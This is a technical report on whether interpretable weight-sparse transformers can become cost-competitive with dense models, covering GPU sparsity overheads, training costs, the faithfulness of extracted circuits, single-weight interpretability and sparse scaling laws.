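# Can interpretable-by-design neural networks become cost-competitive as AI chips change?

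## Background: sparse networks, dense chips and the cost penalty

A neural network is interpretable by design when its makers build or train it so that people can understand its internal parts, rather than trying to explain them after training. The clearest case so far is the weight-sparse transformer, a language model in which nearly every connection has a weight of exactly zero. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained such models on Python code and traced, connection by connection, how one of them chose the right quotation mark to close a string (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They estimated that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of comparable capability.

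Some of that cost comes from chips and software tuned for dense matrices, in which almost every number is nonzero. The rest comes from the networks themselves and how researchers train them, and a better chip would not remove it. Whether such networks can ever compete on cost depends on how large each share is.

### Weights, activations and loss

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it. This running list is called the residual stream, and each slot in it is a residual channel. The model's components include attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform each token's list separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez,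 Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that all the components share.

Each neuron in an MLP multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. One common function, ReLU, keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. A layer computes the totals for all its neurons in a single operation, y = Wx + b, where x is the input, each row of the matrix W holds one neuron's weights, and b holds the constants. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations change with every token.

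Training sets the model's weights. The model predicts the next token, and a loss function measures how far the prediction was from the actual next token. The gradient of the loss gives the direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and an optimiser shifts all the weights slightly. After many repetitions, the loss on text the model hasn't seen is a rough single measure of its capability. From here on, the standard of comparison is a dense model of equal loss.

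### Why neurons are hard to read, and how zeros could help

A trained model is hard to interpret neuron by neuron because most of its neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

The leading explanation for why individual neurons are hard to interpret is superposition, described in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022). A network has to represent more features (properties of the input, such as "this is a date") than it has dimensions, so it gives them directions that are not all perpendicular. For example, a layer with only two numbers can represent two features as perpendicular directions in a plane, or three features as directions 120 degrees apart. With three, a feature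 that is present has a negative overlap with each of the other two, and a ReLU sets negative values to zero. This works as long as the features seldom occur together, which holds for rare features. However, the layer becomes harder to interpret because neither number represents a single feature.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured the packing using features they already knew. They trained a small model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP fire for any token. The resulting neurons mostly stood for one concept each. When they trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the original neurons. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its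 own, so removing superposition may not make every neuron readable.

Weight sparsity is meant to reduce this packing by removing connections. If training forces most weights to zero, each neuron can read from and write to only a few residual channels, so the model cannot easily spread one concept across hundreds of them. Designers widen the network to make up for the lost connections. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) contrasts ordinary neurons, each with thousands of connections, with a larger number of neurons that have a few dozen each. In the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a density of 0.1%. Designers hope that each behaviour in such a network will depend on a small circuit, the set of neurons, channels and connections that carries it out, and that a person can trace it on paper.

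Some evidence suggests that the surviving weights become more legible. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) switched off one weight at a time, noted where the model's predictions changed, had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters, and tested the rule on text not used to write it. In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of nonzero weights passed. The fairest comparison is between a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture, where 9.6% passed in the sparse one and 1.5% in the dense one. The gap is large, but about nine in ten of the sparse model's nonzero weights still lack a reliable short description.

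### How a chip multiplies matrices

An accelerator is a chip designed for fast arithmetic on large arrays, and most accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs). Running a transformer on one mainly involves multiplying matrices. *All About Rooflines*, from How To Scale Your Model, lists three limits on the speed of these multiplications: how fast the chip can calculate, how fast it can move numbers in and out of memory, and how much memory it has. Current chips can calculate faster than they can move numbers, so good performance depends on using each number many times after loading it.

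A GPU achieves this by tiling. According to NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*, it divides the output matrix into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to a group of threads. The group steps through the two input matrices, loads one block of each, multiplies the blocks and adds the result to a running total. Gao and colleagues describe how this works on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations. A dedicated copying unit fetches contiguous blocks from main memory into a small, fast memory on the chip. The blocks then go to the tensor cores, circuits that multiply entire blocks of dense numbers at once. Finally, the GPU writes the finished tile back to main memory.

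Larger output tiles reuse each number loaded from memory more times. For a 256 by 128 tile, each step loads 256 + 128 = 384 numbers and performs 256 × 128 = 32,768 multiplications, or about 85 per number loaded. A 64 by 64 tile performs only 32 per number. NVIDIA's list of tile sizes also marks 256 by 128 as the most efficient and 64 by 64 as the least.

Tensor cores also account for most of the chip's arithmetic. On the H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, they deliver about 989 trillion half-precision operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip, according to figures cited by Gao and colleagues. The rest is mainly general-purpose cores, which can work on single scattered numbers.

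All of this machinery processes zeros the same way as useful numbers, so a mostly empty tile takes as long as a full one. In an example from NVIDIA, a matrix slightly too large for four tiles needs six, and the chip does 1.5 times the arithmetic for 0.39% more necessary work.

Now consider a weight matrix with four nonzero entries out of sixteen, on an imaginary chip that works in tiles of 2 by 2:

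```
0  3 | 0  0
0  0 | 0  5
-----+-----
2  0 | 0  0
0  0 | 7  0
```

Every tile contains one nonzero weight, so the chip can't skip any of them. It moves sixteen numbers and performs sixteen multiplications per token, only four of which are needed. If the same four weights were all in the top-left tile, the matrix would have just as many zeros, but the chip could skip the other three tiles and perform only the four needed multiplications.

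Using larger matrices at lower density helps little. A 64-by-128 weight tile, a realistic size for a GPU, has 8,192 positions, so at 0.1% density it holds about eight nonzero weights. If the nonzero weights are placed at random, fewer than one tile in 3,000 contains only zeros.

The other way is to drop the tiles and list each nonzero weight with its position: row 1, column 2, value 3; row 2, column 4, value 5; and so on. The chip then performs four multiplications instead of sixteen, but it has to store and read the positions as well as the values (twelve numbers here, against sixteen for the full matrix). Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* that when half the weights are zero, the positions can take up as much memory as the remaining values. For each weight, the chip must also look up the matching input, which may be anywhere in memory,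 so the reads are scattered and little data gets reused. The general-purpose cores usually do the work, and on an H100 they have about a sixteenth of the tensor cores' arithmetic speed.

### Kinds of sparsity

The matrix above has weight sparsity, meaning its zeros stay in the same positions for every input. Activation sparsity means that most neurons output zero on a given input, even if all the weights are nonzero. When an activation is zero, a chip could skip the matching column of the next weight matrix, because every weight in that column would be multiplied by zero. If a share ρ of the activations is zero, an ideal chip could therefore run 1/(1 − ρ) times as fast, according to *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026). This speedup is hard to achieve on a GPU because the columns to skip change from token to token, so software cannot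 arrange the data in advance.

Korznikov and colleagues trained a model with sparse activations and dense weights. Gao and colleagues combine weight and activation sparsity, with 1 weight in 1,000 and 1 activation in 4 nonzero, but the weights are much sparser and cause most of the cost problem. A mixture of experts, which consists of dense blocks and runs only a few of them for each token, is often called "sparse" too, but this report counts it as dense because nearly all its weights are nonzero.

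Sparse networks also differ in where the zeros may fall. Under unstructured sparsity, which the OpenAI models use, they can fall anywhere, so training can keep whichever connections help most. Structured sparsity restricts the zeros to patterns the hardware can exploit. In the 2:4 pattern, for instance, which recent NVIDIA chips have circuits for, at most two weights in every group of four are nonzero. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025) reports that unstructured pruning removes far more weights at the same accuracy, but that the programs that run the resulting matrix can be disappointingly slow. A 2:4 matrix is also still half full, which makes it five hundred times as dense as the sparsest interpretable models.

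### What "competitive" means

An interpretable model is competitive if it matches a dense model's capability at the same total cost of training and serving (also called inference, or running the finished model for users). Capability here means loss on the same kind of text. Equal loss does not guarantee equal skill at every task, but Gao and colleagues found that dense models also did badly on most of the tokens that their sparse models predicted badly, so loss is a reasonable measure for this comparison.

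A weaker aim is to be affordable for some uses. A laboratory might accept twenty times the cost for a small model that it studies closely, or for one that covers a narrow and important subject. Gao and colleagues suggest deception and refusal as candidates. Nobody would accept that cost for a product with hundreds of millions of users when a dense model does the same job. Evidence that a method has become affordable therefore doesn't show that it can compete, but the two are easy to confuse because both involve falling prices.

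### The parts of the penalty

Four quantities are enough to break down the serving cost. N_s is the number of weight positions in the sparse model, including zeros, and L0 is the number of those positions that hold a nonzero weight. N_d is the number of weights in a dense model with equal loss. If the comparison model is a mixture of experts, N_d includes only the weights used for each token. The hardware factor, h, is the cost of one useful multiplication in sparse form divided by its cost in dense form.

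If the chip treats the sparse model as an ordinary dense one and multiplies all the zeros,

serving penalty = N_s / N_d.

If it skips the zeros,

serving penalty = h × L0 / N_d.

The ratio L0 / N_d is the model factor. It depends on the networks and on how well researchers can train them, not on the chip. A model factor below 1 means that a nonzero weight in the sparse model contributes more, on average, than a weight in the dense one. This is plausible because the choice of which thousandth of the positions to fill also carries information. If the model factor were 1 or more, sparse models could not be cheaper than dense ones on any chip where a sparse multiplication costs at least as much as a dense one.

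According to *Heterogeneous Structured Pruning Under Resource Constraints for Hardware-Efficient Large Language Models* (2026), removing a weight saves money only if the chip, the software and the storage format can all take advantage of its absence. The hardware factor, h, measures how far they fall short.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a sparse model has N_s = 1 billion weight positions, of which L0 = 1 million are nonzero, and a dense model with N_d = 5 million weights reaches the same loss. Run densely, the sparse model costs N_s/N_d = 200 times as much to serve as the dense one. If zeros are skipped, the penalty is the model factor, L0/N_d = 0.2, multiplied by h. At h = 100 the sparse model costs 20 times as much, and at h = 5 the two cost the same.

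The figure of 100 is supported by Gao and colleagues' report that kernels (programs that carry out a single operation on the chip) for the general-purpose cores are faster than dense computation on the tensor cores only below a density of 1%. At that density they perform a hundredth of the multiplications, so to break even each multiplication must take about a hundred times as long. Even on one chip, h varies with the density, the shape of the matrix and the number of tokens processed together. For a single token, the operation multiplies a matrix by a vector, which according to NVIDIA is always limited by memory traffic, so the time depends on the number of bytes moved. A two-byte weight stored with a two-byte position takes up twice as many bytes as a dense weight, so in that favourable case h could in principle approach 2.

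Training is harder to rescue. Each training step involves three matrix products of equal size: one to compute the layer's output, one to pass the error signal back to the layer below, and one to compute the gradient for the weights. The first two involve the sparse weight matrix and can skip its zeros. The third multiplies two sets of activations and error signals, both largely dense, and yields a gradient for all N_s positions, because the method of Gao and colleagues needs to know which of the absent weights deserve to come back. If that product stays dense,

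training penalty = (⅔ × h × L0 + ⅓ × N_s) / N_d,

provided both models train on the same number of tokens. In the hypothetical example this gives:

| How the chip runs the sparse model | Serving penalty | Training penalty | Total, if the dense model's budget is half training, half serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies every zero | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Skips zeros, h = 100 | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Skips zeros, h = 5 | 1 | about 67 | about 34 |

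The chip that brings serving to parity barely helps with training, where the dense gradient accounts for nearly all the cost. The formula also omits some training overhead. Adam, the standard optimiser, keeps two running averages for each position, which in the example means a billion pairs for a million weights. Gao and colleagues also start from a fully dense network and thin it out gradually over the first half of training, so for much of that time there are few zeros to skip. They regard these as tractable engineering problems and mention an existing remedy for the gradient, which chooses the positions to fill only occasionally and so spreads the computation over many steps. Without a change like this to the algorithm, the hypothetical model would fail the test of equal total cost even on a chip that ran it perfectly.

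## Training experiments: what weight sparsity buys and costs

Measurements of weight sparsity's benefits and drawbacks come mainly from one family of models, which Gao and colleagues trained at OpenAI in 2025 and presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Two later studies tested whether these models are as easy to interpret as they first appeared.

### How OpenAI trained the models

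The architecture is close to GPT-2, a dense language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Most of the sparse models have 8 layers and 2,048 residual channels and process at most 256 tokens at a time. Two larger OpenAI models generated the training data, which consists of 10 billion tokens of simple, repetitive Python and 25 billion tokens closer to ordinary Python. Gao and colleagues hoped the simple code would make circuits easier to see in small models, but they did not test how much it mattered.

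In each training step, the optimiser first adjusts every weight as usual. The training program then keeps the same fraction of entries in every matrix, choosing those with the largest absolute values, and resets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return if the next adjustment makes it larger than the smallest surviving weight, which it then replaces. The rule also covers the constants and the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. A milder version of the rule keeps the largest quarter of activations.

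Gao and colleagues compared this rule with a smoother method, which adds an estimate of the number of nonzero weights to the loss so that training determines which weights become zero. On a toy language task, the smoother method gave slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

The model keeps one dense part, a 2,048 by 2,048 table of scores for each possible next token given the current one. The model adds the current token's row to its output. People can read this table directly, and it means the sparse weights don't have to encode common token pairs.

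### Smaller circuits at equal loss

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to follow a variable name with `.add` if the variable is a set and with `+=` if it is a string.

For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do it. A circuit is made of nodes, which are single neurons, single channels inside an attention head, and single points where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Gradient descent learned which nodes to turn off, balancing errors on the task against the number of nodes left on. A node that was off stayed fixed at its average activation over the training text, a method called mean ablation. The target was a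 task loss of 0.15, equivalent to about 86% probability on the right token. The researchers measured a circuit's size by counting the edges, or nonzero weights, between the remaining nodes.

Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Keeping only the circuit preserved the model's performance on the task, and removing only the circuit greatly reduced that performance.

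The clearest example is the circuit that closes strings, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it records where the string began. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type. An attention head ten layers later uses both. Such a head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and copies more of the value from tokens whose keys match. In this head, the key depends on the first neuron and the value depends on the second, so the head copies the type of the opening mark to the end of the string, where it raises the probability of the matching mark. The two neurons and the two attention channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, so a person could check every one.

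A more complex circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. Some residual channels mark open brackets, an attention head averages those marks over the preceding text, and a later head turns the average into a yes-or-no answer about nesting. If this account is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Gao and colleagues tested this, and the full model made the predicted mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This result is probably the best argument for spending a lot of compute on a small readable model, because studying that model exposed a weakness in ordinary ones.

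But circuits quickly become harder to read as tasks get harder. The six channels at the core of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts that the short description leaves out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily trace this circuit without examples of the task to guide them. They explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Before that, an automated search ran the pruning 256 times for each combination of model and task.

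The size of the advantage may also depend on how researchers look for circuits in the dense model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that an ordinary language model's behaviour can be described as sparsely with its MLP neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of mostly inactive features. If dense models' neurons are good enough for tracing circuits, the advantage of weight sparsity may be smaller than the sixteenfold figure suggests.

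### Adding zeros improves both loss and readability

At a fixed size, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its loss. Gao and colleagues call the best available combinations of loss and circuit size the capability-interpretability frontier. They found that wider models improve this frontier. When the number of nonzero weights was held fixed, wider models had both lower loss and smaller circuits.

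Part of the explanation is that a larger matrix offers more choices of where to place the nonzero weights. Specifying which L0 of N positions are nonzero takes roughly L0 × log₂(eN/L0) bits when L0 is much smaller than N. At a density of 0.1%, this is about 11 bits per nonzero weight, and each doubling of N with L0 fixed adds one more. A wider network also spreads the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer connections and is easier to interpret.

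This improvement comes entirely from adding zeros, so its cost depends on the chip. Doubling the number of weight positions doubles the cost on a chip that multiplies every zero, but a chip that skips zeros can serve the wider model for little more. Such chips would therefore make it cheaper to improve interpretability by widening the network, though the dense gradient in training would still grow with every added position.

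Training for longer is a poor substitute. More tokens lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

Gao and colleagues write in their ICML abstract that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights "remains a challenge". When they announced the work, they said their main goal was a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights. Even if each nonzero weight in a sparse model could replace ten dense weights, a sparse equivalent of GPT-3 would need 17.5 billion nonzero weights, hundreds of times more than in any model shown to stay interpretable.

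### Where the training cost comes from

Gao and colleagues apply their estimate of 100 to 1,000 times to both training and inference, but they don't show a calculation for it. They trained without sparse kernels, so the chip still multiplied the zeros, because early experiments showed that using such kernels would require rebuilding their code in a way that slowed research.

Sparse kernels would remove only part of the training computation, because the program would still have to compute the dense gradient. Suppose, in line with the remedy Gao and colleagues mention, that it computed the full gradient only once every hundred steps and otherwise computed gradients only for weights that were already nonzero. In the earlier hypothetical example with h = 5, the training penalty would fall from about 67 to about 1.7. Gao and colleagues believe something like this may be possible, but they report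 no test of whether the loss and the circuits would be as good.

The optimiser's running averages are harder to shrink. Gao and colleagues tried keeping averages only for the most important positions, up to some multiple of L0, but training got noticeably worse at any reasonable multiple. The options they list include using simpler optimisers that store less, combining two optimisers, or accepting the loss in quality if the savings are large enough.

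Gradual thinning also adds computation, which the figure of 1.7 leaves out. If density falls in a straight line from 100% to 0.1% over the first half of training, it averages about 25% over the whole run. Even a chip that skipped every zero would do about a quarter of the dense arithmetic in the products that involve the weights. In the hypothetical example, this alone would keep the training penalty above 30. For their largest and sparsest models, Gao and colleagues extended the thinning to 80% of training, which raises the average density to about 40%. They found that slow thinning helps a lot, but they also tried schedules that finish within the first few steps and reached a similar final loss. If those schedules work as well in larger models, most of this extra computation would be unnecessary.

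Selecting the largest entries also takes a significant share of the running time, because the standard routine in PyTorch, the software library they used, sorts the numbers. Their replacement searches for a cut-off value by trying one, counting the entries above it, and halving the search range until the count is right. It needs few memory writes and ran much faster. Approximate selection would be faster still, and training seems to tolerate it as long as selection is exact in the final steps.

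Some of the waste comes from the networks themselves. Training uses compute on many dead neurons, which never activate. Gao and colleagues forced each neuron to keep at least four nonzero weights, but this raised the loss, and they hope for better ways to restart dead neurons. They also used attention heads with only 16 channels each, which seemed easier to interpret but run less efficiently.

Gao and colleagues think the problems with the gradient, the averages and the thinning can be solved. But they do not think sparse kernels can ever match dense ones, even on specialised chips, because irregular connections need extra chip area.

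### A rough estimate of the model factor

All of these costs come from finding the weights. The model factor, L0/N_d, is the number of nonzero weights in a sparse model divided by the number of weights in a dense model of equal loss. Gao and colleagues do not report this ratio, and they compare a sparse and a dense model of equal loss without stating how many weights each has. OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the release that accompanies the research, gives total sizes for two sparse models, 118 million and 475 million weight positions, counting zeros. The sparse models in its main comparison include versions with 0.9, 1.9, 3.7 and 7.4 million nonzero weights. The release also includes three dense models of different widths, but it does not pair sparse and dense models by loss.

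The cost estimate does allow a rough calculation. If the sparse models multiplied every zero, and both kinds of model trained on similar amounts of text, then N_s/N_d was somewhere between 100 and 1,000. Multiplying by the density gives the model factor:

L0 / N_d = (L0 / N_s) × (N_s / N_d).

At a density of 0.1%, the result is between 0.1 and 1. At 1%, it is between 1 and 10.

These ranges are loose because Gao and colleagues do not say which density their estimate refers to, or whether it includes extra steps such as selecting the largest entries. The dense table of token pairs also complicates the comparison, since its 4.2 million entries may outnumber the nonzero weights in the rest of the model. Depending on where the true values fall in these ranges, serving the sparse model on a chip that skipped zeros with no overhead would cost between a tenth as much and ten times as much as serving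 the dense one.

### Whether the circuits are faithful

A small circuit is useful only if it describes what the model actually does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the OpenAI experiments on simple English stories, using three sparse models and one dense model. Each had two layers and between 0.5 and 1.4 million nonzero weights. On two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss, as Gao and colleagues had found. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and the difference was smaller than on the pronoun tasks.

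Several checks suggested that some of the circuits were unfaithful, meaning they did the task differently from the full model, even though the circuits had looked sensible when Drori read through them.

One check used a meaningless task in which the correct next word was "when" after the start of a sentence about a girl, such as "when rita went to the woods", and "is" after one about a boy. The full model had no reason to have learned this. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required answer more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the real pronoun task at a similar loss. So at least part of the apparent mechanism must have come from the pruning.

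Drori also compared the same nodes before and after pruning. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the last word to the name, which provides the information needed to predict "he" or "she". In the pruned circuit, that head attends equally to every word, and it works only because the remaining value channels are close to zero except on names. Other nodes responded to different features after pruning. One was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the circuit, and another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

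Most worryingly, many pruned circuits failed on sentences unlike those used to find them. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. The sentences Drori used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by predicting the gender opposite to the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it didn't rely on this shortcut. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used the shortcut and failed on nearly every same-gender sentence, so they were a very poor guide to the full model's behaviour on those sentences.

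A reply under Drori's post offers a plausible cause. In a large network, a search over which nodes to switch off can find a combination of removals whose effects add up to the right answer, even if the remaining nodes do little of the computation. The reply proposes a harsher test, which a circuit passes only if it still works when an adversary chooses which of the discarded nodes to switch off, trying to make the loss as high as possible.

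Drori also found that small circuits can gain an unfair advantage from the way the network rescales its activations just before the output. Pruning makes the activations smaller, so the rescaling magnifies whatever is left, and a few weak contributions can look decisive. When Drori froze the scaling at the full model's values, circuits became much larger. Freezing made them generalise better in one model and worse in another, so it doesn't fully solve the problem.

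Drori blames the pruning algorithm for these results and says they have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. Drori also set discarded nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits in those models, whereas Gao and colleagues fixed them at their average values. Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, but that the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have had about 100 nodes.

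Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fall short of a stricter standard, causal scrubbing, which requires that a discarded node can take any value it has on real text without harming the circuit. The sixteenfold advantage was therefore measured on circuits that pass a fairly lenient test. Both the sparse and the dense circuits would probably be larger under the stricter standard, but neither study measures by how much.

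### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid this problem in their single-weight study by switching off only one weight at a time, so there is no combination of removals for a search to exploit.

The language model that writes the rules proposes up to 100 for each weight, for example "the current token is `import` or `from`". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then run the sparse model with the weight active only where the rule holds, and calculate how much of the weight's effect comes back:

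recovery = (loss with the weight off − loss with it on only where the rule holds) / (loss with the weight off − normal loss).

They repeat the calculation with the weight active only where the rule does *not* hold. A weight passes if the rule recovers at least 75% of the effect and its opposite recovers at most 25%. The rule must also apply to at most half of all tokens, which excludes rules that are nearly always true. The `import` rule recovered all of its weight's effect, and its opposite recovered none.

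They scored each rule on the text used to write it, on one fresh sample, and on ten more samples. The average over those ten had to meet the threshold reliably. The last model in the table, Pythia-70m, is a small dense model trained on general text.

| Model | Same text | One fresh sample | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
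| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The advantage of sparse models grows with the strictness of the test. Between Drori's two models, it is about two to one on a single fresh sample and more than six to one across ten. The dense models lose more on the stricter test because many of their passes were luck. Lasting differences between weights explained 85 to 90% of the variation in scores in the sparse models, compared with 47% in Pythia-70m. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an ICML 2026 abstract of this work, reports 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones. Those ranges match the single-sample column, so they make sparse models look more readable than the ten-sample results do, but with a smaller advantage over dense models.

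The pass rates also depend on which language model writes the rules. Switching between four language models changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points but didn't change the ranking of the models being tested. The ranking is therefore much stronger evidence than any single pass rate.

The test undercounts interpretable weights because its rules use only a few neighbouring tokens. A weight that matters only inside an unfinished string would fail even if its role were clear. But the test is lenient in another way, because a rule can show when a weight matters without showing what it does. The rules still give more detail than a label for a whole neuron. In OpenAI's model, for example, one neuron fires mainly on numbers. Each of its nine nonzero input weights received a separate rule, and several of the rules picked out numbers with one, two or three digits.

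Together with Drori's results, this suggests that sparse training does make the weights more readable, whatever the faults of the pruning method. But the improvement is still partial, despite a hundredfold or greater penalty. Even among the weights that affect the loss most, only about one in four has a reliable short description.

### Attempts to speed up or extend the training

Drori's code provides the clearest speed improvement so far, training about three times as fast as OpenAI's in Drori's own tests. Drori also replaced the linear thinning schedule with an exponential one, which removes most of the weights early, and found that it slightly improved the loss. At a final density of 0.1%, an exponential schedule over the first half of training would lower the average density from about 25% to about 7%. In the hypothetical example, thinning's minimum contribution to the training penalty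 would fall from above 30 to about 10, although the new schedule saves nothing on today's dense kernels.

These experiments have not made the models bigger. Drori's widest model has 0.9 million nonzero weights at a density of 1 in 500, which implies about 450 million weight positions, including zeros, close to the 475 million in OpenAI's model. Another outside run of OpenAI's procedure, *no_topk*, has two layers, 3,072 residual channels and a density of 1%, and was trained on a billion tokens of the same stories. Outside researchers can evidently reproduce the method, but neither project has tested it beyond the tens of millions of nonzero weights at which OpenAI's researchers ran into difficulty.

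Several groups instead try to add sparsity to an existing dense model, which would avoid most of the training penalty. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes a trained model's attention patterns sparse while preserving its original loss, but leaves open whether training with sparsity from the start would give simpler circuits. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) replaces a dense weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones. According to the released *Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints*, doing this to one MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small raised the loss by 0.0009 when half of the entries were zero and by 0.008 when three-quarters were. Both increases are small, but they come from changing a single matrix, and the second is about nine times the first. A density of 25% is also still 250 times that of OpenAI's sparsest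 models.

That difference in density affects what researchers can conclude from a circuit. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short post about the OpenAI work, one of the researchers calls training from scratch a downside that the team accepts in exchange for very clean circuits. When a weight is exactly zero, researchers know that the connection has no effect. In a converted model that keeps a quarter of its entries, they have far more connections to rule out.

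## Scaling studies: how much capability each nonzero weight carries

Working backwards from OpenAI's cost estimate gave a model factor between 0.1 and 1 at a density of 0.1%. Scaling studies measure the model factor more directly, though at much higher densities. Researchers train many models of different sizes and densities, then fit a formula that predicts the loss of models they haven't trained.

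### Reading the model factor from a scaling law

For dense models, the usual formula is the Chinchilla law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Researchers fit the other constants to experimental results. Because α is small, reducing the loss slightly requires a much larger model. At α = 0.25, halving the first term takes sixteen times as many weights.

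A sparse scaling law counts only the nonzero weights, L0, and multiplies the first term by a factor F that depends on the density:

loss = A × F / L0^α + B / D^β + E.

For a dense model F is 1. If F is below 1, the sparse model has a lower loss than a dense model with the same number of nonzero weights. To find the dense model that matches it on the same data, set the two first terms equal:

N_d = L0 × F^(−1/α).

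Each nonzero weight is therefore worth F^(−1/α) dense weights, and the model factor, L0/N_d, is the inverse of that number.

### The published fits

Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) fitted the first law of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*. They trained 48 language models and 112 image models with between 0.66 and 85 million nonzero weights, at densities down to 12.5%. Each sparse run started with a larger dense network and gradually removed the smallest weights between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through training.

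At a given density, a nonzero weight was worth about the same number of dense weights in small and large models. In the language models, that number was 1.59 at 50% density, 2.16 at 25% and 2.63 at 12.5%, and the image models had almost identical values. The researchers then tested the scaling law on a language model with nearly seven times as many nonzero weights as any used to fit it, and the model's loss was close to the prediction.

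In their language fit, α is 0.245 and

F = (16.8 × density^0.722 + 45) / 61.8.

Because of the constant 45, F cannot fall below 45/61.8, or 0.73, however sparse the model becomes. A nonzero weight can therefore never be worth more than about 3.65 dense ones. The researchers chose a formula that levels off because the gains were shrinking quickly, so this limit is partly an assumption. At around 1 nonzero weight in 64, the loss was sometimes slightly worse, which they attribute to imperfect pruning and optimisation.

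The measurements have held up fairly well. In *Compression Scaling Laws*, Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025) repeated them with larger, better-tuned language models and found 1.74 at 50% density and 2.49 at 25%.

The newest fit reaches a little further. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, trained models with 15 to 960 million nonzero weights at densities down to 6.25%, or 1 in 16. Their networks were sparse from the first step. At intervals, the training program removed the weakest connections and added the same number of new ones at random. For text that the model sees only once, they fitted α = 0.327 and

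F = density^(−0.0097) − 0.273 × (1 − density)^0.847.

At 90% sparsity the density is 0.1, so F = 1.023 − 0.250 = 0.773. Raising 0.773 to the power −1/0.327 gives 2.2, so one nonzero weight provides as much capability as 2.2 dense weights. The table below shows the same calculation at other densities. An asterisk marks a density lower than any in the data used for that fit.

| Density | Dense weights per nonzero weight, 2023 language fit | Dense weights per nonzero weight, 2026 fit | Model factor |
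|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.62–0.63 |
| 25% | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.46–0.50 |
| 10% | 2.8* | 2.2 | 0.36–0.45 |
| 1% | 3.5* | 2.2* | 0.29–0.46 |
| 0.1% | 3.6* | 2.0* | 0.28–0.50 |

The fits agree at 50% density and diverge below 25%. In the 2026 fit, the gain peaks at a density of about 4% and declines at lower densities. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the fixed amount of text in their experiments. As density falls at a constant L0, the full network grows, and eventually there is too little data to make use of the extra positions.

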